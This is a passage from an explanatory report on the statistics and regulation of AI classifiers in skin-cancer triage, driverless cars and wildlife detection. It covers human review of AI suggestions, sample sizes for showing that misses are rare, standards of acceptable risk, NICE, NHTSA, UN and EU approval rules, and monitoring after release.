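*Bias in the Loop* (2025) suggests that this difference in effort matters. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions on a task unrelated to wildlife. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. A wildlife project could therefore let reviewers mark a label as wrong without naming the right species, and pass those pictures to a specialist.

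### When a handover helps

Whether review reduces the number of errors depends on how often the software is wrong and what the reviewer changes. Let w be the share of reviewed cases with a wrong label, c the share of those wrong labels that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right labels that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Review reduces errors if

c × w > s × (1 − w).

The very experienced radiologists gave the right answer for 45.5% of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. If a reviewer corrects wrong labels at that rate and the classifier is wrong in one case in ten, review reduces errors only if the reviewer changes fewer than 5.1% of the right labels to wrong ones. For a reviewer who corrects wrong labels at the inexperienced radiologists' rate, the limit is 2.2%. Reviewers have to be more careful about overruling a more accurate classifier. If the classifier is wrong in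 only one case in 100, the limit for the very experienced reviewer falls to 0.5%.

In medicine, these errors also cause different amounts of harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, reviewing the lesions that DERM cleared would find about two more cancers and keep 264 people in the urgent pathway. If a missed cancer counts as 20 units of harm and a referral as 0.3, as before, the review prevents 40 units and causes 79. It would be worthwhile only if a missed cancer were at least about 40 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy.

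A handover is most likely to add safety when the person can find out something the software could not, for example by examining the patient. The system must also stay safe while the person decides, as the stopped Waymo did. A car heading for a pedestrian could hit them before the person has decided.

### Better interfaces and training

Some researchers think that better design and training can prevent most of these failures, and some evidence supports this. In the hospital experiment, clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed only 2 percentage points more treatments when the AI withheld predictions than when they worked without the AI. The increase was 13 points for clinicians who had never used such software. But only 78 of the 259 clinicians had used it, and they tended to be older and were more likely to be physicians, so experience with the software may not explain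 the difference.

Warnings may help as well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with the help of a biased AI. Warning them about its errors reduced its influence. But the samples, the disease and the AI were all invented, and a warning that works in a short experiment may lose its effect after months of mostly correct labels.

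Changing how a classifier's output is displayed has mixed effects. In the skin experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, people improved when they saw scores for all seven diagnoses, but not when they saw a single probability of malignancy or similar pictures with known diagnoses. The full scores also misled people when the researchers falsified them. The researchers conclude that the trust people need to benefit from good advice also leaves them vulnerable to bad advice.

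A more promising approach is to hide the AI's answer until the person has decided. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgments mathematically, instead of showing people the AI's advice and letting them revise their judgments. Its data include an earlier experiment in which 37 dermatologists judged whether lesions needed a biopsy.

A clinic could follow up every patient whom either the classifier or the dermatologist flags. If the classifier misses 5% of cancers and the dermatologist misses 10%, together they would miss only 0.5%, provided their errors were independent. In practice they would miss more, because some lesions are hard for both. The rule also requires the dermatologist to look at every case, and it produces more false alarms. If the classifier clears 70% of harmless lesions and the dermatologist 80%, both would clear only 56%, again assuming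 independent errors.

Managers can also measure how attentive reviewers are. Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could add photographs of confirmed melanomas to the images its software has cleared and count how many the reviewers catch. Waymo could test its remote assistants with recordings of school buses with their stop arms out.

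## How much evidence is enough, and who decides

Suppose a hospital hides 60 photographs of confirmed melanomas among its reviewers' cases, and the reviewers catch every one. This shows only that they probably miss fewer than one melanoma in 20. To show that they miss fewer than one in 1,000, the hospital would need to hide about 3,000 melanomas, and the reviewers would have to catch them all.

### The arithmetic of rare misses

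If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p,

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Each miss during the test raises the number of cases required.

| To be 95% confident that misses are below | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With five misses |
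|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | 208 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 10,500 |

The DERM+ study mentioned earlier shows what a respectable medical trial can establish. According to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026), its 992 usable images included 102 squamous cell carcinomas, and the software found all of them. The true miss rate could still be as high as 2.9%. The software found 93.7% of the 126 melanomas and missed eight, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate for melanoma at about 11%.

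Collecting 3,000 melanomas is possible but slow. In the analysis of 33,693 lesions that Skin Analytics cites, 835 were melanomas, so a tester would need about 120,000 similar lesions. Even a classifier that missed only one melanoma in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have just a 22% chance of passing a test that allowed no misses in 3,000. To accept good systems as well as reject bad ones, a tester has to allow some misses and collect more cases.

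Road deaths are rarer still. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year and more than 36,000 people die, or roughly one death per 92 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower, or about 435 million with one death. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the smaller figure, but the national average includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

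### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand cases

Developers can't avoid these numbers by counting video frames. A detector that finds a woman in a yellow coat in one frame will very likely find her in the next, so the second frame adds little evidence. If 100 pedestrians each appear in 100 frames and the detector never misses, the formula applied to 10,000 frames gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate, which is lower than the evidence supports.

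Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent cases the frames are worth:

effective cases = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here N is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per pedestrian, and ρ measures how strongly errors are correlated across frames of the same pedestrian. ρ is 0 if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if the detector either finds each pedestrian in every frame or misses them in every frame.

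| ρ | Effective cases | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Even a weak correlation makes more than nine-tenths of the frames worthless as evidence. Testers can't estimate the correlation, ρ, from a test without misses, because there are no errors to compare. Unless a developer has a good estimate from an earlier test, it is safest to count each pedestrian once, according to whether the detector found them in time for the car to stop. Several photographs of one mole should likewise count as one case. Pedestrians filmed on the same street on the same morning also share a background and lighting, so a tester needs many streets and days as well as many people.

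### Four standards of acceptable risk

A bound on the miss rate is useful only if somebody has decided what rate is acceptable. People use at least four standards.

The most lenient standard requires a system to do as well as the average person who does the job now. A stricter one compares it with a careful expert, such as a sober and attentive driver or an experienced dermatologist. Safety engineers more often ask whether any known hazard still carries an unreasonable risk, so good performance elsewhere can't compensate for a dangerous weakness. The fourth standard requires developers to reduce risk as far as is practicable, even if the system already outperforms people. In British safety law, since a Court of Appeal ruling in 1949, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

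An invented driverless car shows how these standards can conflict. The table gives pedestrian injuries per 10 million miles.

| | Lit roads (90% of miles) | Unlit roads (10%) | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.30 |
| Careful driver | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| Driverless car | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.48 |

The car injures far fewer pedestrians than the average driver and slightly fewer than the careful driver, but on unlit roads it injures twice as many as the careful driver. A regulator who assessed each hazard separately would probably keep the car off those roads until the developer fixed the problem.

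Suppose that infrared cameras would reduce the car's rate on unlit roads from 3.0 to 1.0, and that the fleet drives 100 million miles a year. The cameras would prevent two injuries a year. If they cost £400,000 a year, each injury prevented costs £200,000. Somebody who values preventing an average injury at £100,000 has to decide whether twice that amount is grossly disproportionate. If it isn't, the car without cameras fails the fourth standard, even though it does better overall than a careful driver. A system can also pass the fourth standard while being worse than an expert, if no affordable change would improve it.

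The choice also depends on who bears the risk. Patients can refuse to let software assess a mole, and NICE requires informed consent, but pedestrians can't opt out of meeting driverless cars. That is a reason to hold the cars to a stricter standard than the average driver.

### Certification and conditional use for skin classifiers

DERM's use in the NHS depends on separate decisions about whether the company may sell it and whether hospitals should use it.

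European device law puts diagnostic software in class III, the highest class, if a wrong answer could lead to death or irreversible harm. Before it goes on sale, a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices) examines the manufacturer's evidence. The law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, which is close to the fourth standard, but it sets no minimum sensitivity for melanoma. Skin Analytics points out that pacemakers are in the same class, but the class reflects how much harm an error could do and how closely somebody has checked the product, not how accurate it is.

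To decide whether the NHS should use DERM, NICE's committee compared the software with dermatologists. In one study, DERM found 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists who reviewed photographs found 97.0%. These percentages are consistent with DERM missing four of 67 cancers and the dermatologists missing two. The uncertainty ranges, 84.7% to 98.1% for DERM and 88.7% to 99.5% for the dermatologists, largely overlapped. In another study, DERM did slightly better than face-to-face dermatologists. NICE concluded that there was no evidence DERM was less sensitive.

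This finding is weaker than evidence that DERM is equally sensitive, and the committee acknowledged that neither study had tested for equivalence. A small study can easily miss a real difference. If DERM and dermatologists both find 95% of cancers, a trial would need about 1,470 cancers in each group for an 80% chance of showing that DERM is less than two percentage points worse. It would need fewer cancers if both assessed the same lesions.

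This is why the committee's three-year recommendation depends on further evidence. The company has to report to NICE every year, and NICE can withdraw the recommendation if the evidence isn't provided. Hospitals must monitor DERM's performance and may need further safeguards, such as professional review for more patients.

People with black or brown skin get the extra review because the data include too few cancers in these groups to show that misses are rare. Stakeholders told NICE that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK. In the two studies above, 1% and 0% of participants had black skin. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers among people with brown or black skin, but the committee said there was still little data. With ten cancers and no misses, for example, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

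NICE's recommendation has limits. In Skin Analytics' NHS data, about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were unsuitable for DERM, for example because they were hidden by hair, under a nail, or on a palm or sole. The recommendation covers pictures taken with a dermoscopic lens. Skin Analytics says its new version for ordinary smartphones also has a class III mark, but that mark doesn't bring the new version within the recommendation.

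In March 2026, NICE updated its list of missing evidence. Skin Analytics says the rollout in South East England runs for three years, so it should last until about autumn 2029, more than a year after NICE's evidence period ends in May 2028. NICE had advised hospitals to allow for a possible change in its recommendation when negotiating contract lengths. If the final evidence is disappointing, the region will have to reorganise its clinics.

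The rollout could also answer most of the committee's questions. Based on NICE's referral figures, a region of 9 million people should have about 94,000 urgent referrals a year, including roughly 5,600 cancers. If a quarter are unsuitable for DERM, about 4,200 cancers remain. One year's results could be enough to measure DERM's sensitivity to within about half a percentage point, provided somebody traced the cancers it missed.

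Alexander (2026), in *FDA reclassifies skin lesion diagnostic devices*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved optical devices for detecting melanoma from class III to the less strict class II in March, with special controls. Makers normally have to prove that a class III device is safe and effective. For class II, they usually only have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets the controls. Critics of this route worry that standards can slip if each new device is slightly worse than the last. The US and European classes have different definitions. A device that helps a doctor to decide is also less risky than software that discharges patients, so the FDA's order doesn't imply that it would approve autonomous discharge.

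### Self-certification and prior approval for cars

No US authority has to approve the safety of a new car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards and can require a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, called this approach "elegant and effective", according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy the technology.

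Tesla began commercial use of its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. Tesla itself certified that the car met all applicable standards, although it has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the regulator opened an audit the same day. The cars could carry passengers during the audit. NHTSA wants to see the data behind the certificate and how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply.

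A company whose car doesn't meet the standards can apply for an exemption. One of the four legal grounds is that the car is at least as safe overall as cars that comply, so the benchmark is ordinary vehicles rather than a careful driver. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now grants these exemptions with operating terms that the agency can change. A company might start with slow trips in a small area and later ask to expand, much as supporters of staged release recommend.

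None of this requires a driverless car's detector to reach a particular miss rate. Many of NHTSA's recent proposals adapt older rules on wipers, brakes and other equipment to cars without a driver. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes one on lighting, issued in October. In March, the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving itself. By law, these must be objective and practicable, so NHTSA will have to turn "drives safely" into tests that a manufacturer can repeat.

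Under European rules, an authority must approve a car before the manufacturer sells it. For fully automated vehicles, the EU regulation requires both performance tests and documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

New international rules take the same approach. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted requirements for driverless vehicles that include an audited safety management system, credible tests and monitoring after release. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these vehicles must pose no unreasonable risk and must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules combine two of the four standards. The invented car above would meet the careful-driver standard but could still fail the rules because of unlit roads.

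*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft rules set no single performance figure. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case than on tests with a pass mark. This makes sense because no practical track test could show that a car rarely hits pedestrians, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the manufacturer and the approval authority.

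Proposed guidance on the rules would let each manufacturer explain how it defines a "competent and careful" driver, with no method presumed better than another, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. A manufacturer could use crash data or a model of an ideal driver. The choice affects how hard the standard is to meet. In the Santa Monica collision, for example, a model driver more cautious than Waymo's would have been harder to match.

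The new rules are not yet binding everywhere. Countries have six months to object to the regulation on vehicle approval under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), so it can't take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law. The United States voted for it but would still have to do this before it bound American manufacturers.

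Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must obtain authorisation for a vehicle and then take responsibility for how it drives. In 2025, ministers said they intended to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The American system lets safer cars reach the road sooner, but it can also let dangerous ones reach it sooner. Prior approval lets an outsider look for gaps in the safety argument before anyone is at risk, but the outsider still can't measure the rate of very rare failures. Both systems therefore depend heavily on what happens after release.

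### Dates under the EU AI Act

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in 2026. The new dates depend on how the Act classifies a product, and it puts pedestrian detection, melanoma diagnosis and animal recognition in different categories.

| Product | Treatment under the AI Act | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Skin classifier that needs outside certification | High-risk, as a product under EU safety law (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
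| Pedestrian detector in a car | Vehicle-approval law applies instead | No date of its own |
| Roadside animal warning | High-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Wildlife camera or bird detector at a wind farm | Normally not high-risk | None |

The third row is open to interpretation. A sign that warns drivers about elk protects people, so an authority could reasonably treat its classifier as a safety component. Device law already applies to skin classifiers, so they remain regulated during the delay. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

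### When only animals are at risk

No authority certifies a classifier whose mistakes can harm only animals. A wind-farm operator can buy a camera system that has no approval like DERM's. Instead, the law applies to the harm itself. In the United States, killing an eagle without a permit is illegal, and a permit can require a wind farm to look for carcasses. An operator whose classifier misses eagles may therefore break wildlife law even if the classifier has excellent test scores.

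German law goes further and lists camera systems that stop turbines for birds among its recognised protective measures. An authority that accepts such a system in place of other restrictions, such as shutting turbines down at certain times of year, needs evidence that the system detects the relevant species far enough away. By the same sample-size bound, an operator needs 59 separate approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than one approaching red kite in 20. Repeated detections of one kite circling the turbine do not count as separate approaches.

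For wildlife photographs, the scientists who use the data usually set the standard. In a population study, they can tolerate a high miss rate if they have measured it and corrected for it. Legal duties arise mainly when cameras photograph people, because privacy law then applies.

### Monitoring and updates after approval

European device law requires the maker of a class III product to collect data on its use, report serious incidents and update a safety report at least once a year. NICE mentions that hospitals pay less for DERM if they share biopsy results with the company. That helps, but cleared patients rarely have a biopsy, so the company can detect false alarms much more readily than misses from these results.

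A single hospital would be slow to notice a problem. Suppose it sees 300 skin cancers a year and the classifier finds 97% of them, missing nine. After an update, the classifier finds only 94% and misses 18. The hospital investigates if it learns of an unusually large number of misses in a year, and it sets the limit so that chance alone triggers an investigation about one year in 25.

| Missed cancers that come to light within the year | Limit for investigating | Chance of noticing the decline |
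|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 79% |
| Half | 9 | 54% |

If only half the misses are discovered, the hospital has just slightly better than an even chance of noticing within a year that misses have doubled. Eighteen trusts that pooled their results would notice much sooner, which is a good argument for the national governance framework that NICE suggested.

Car crashes are easier to trace. US companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA received 517 reports about automated driving systems between June and December 2025. Its follow-up of such crash reports, including those about driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. For driverless cars, a recall often means a software update. The regulator then has to check whether the update worked, as the query about Waymo and school buses shows. The UN rules also require vehicles to record safety-relevant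 data, so investigators can reconstruct what the system detected.

Every update raises the question of how much of the old evidence still applies. DERM's algorithm doesn't change as it is used on more patients, only when the company releases a new version. In Europe, a notified body must approve significant changes to a class III device before release. The FDA lets manufacturers agree a plan in advance that specifies which changes they may make and which tests each new version must pass.

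Developers can build on the evidence for an earlier version by running the old and new versions on the same stored images and examining the cases on which they disagree. Suppose that, among 1,000 confirmed cancers, the new version finds 12 that the old one missed and misses four that the old one found. If neither version were better, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur only 3.8% of the time. The 16 disagreements are fair evidence of an improvement, but the developer should look closely at the four new misses. If all four are on dark skin, the update has made the classifier worse for the patients about whom there was the least evidence.
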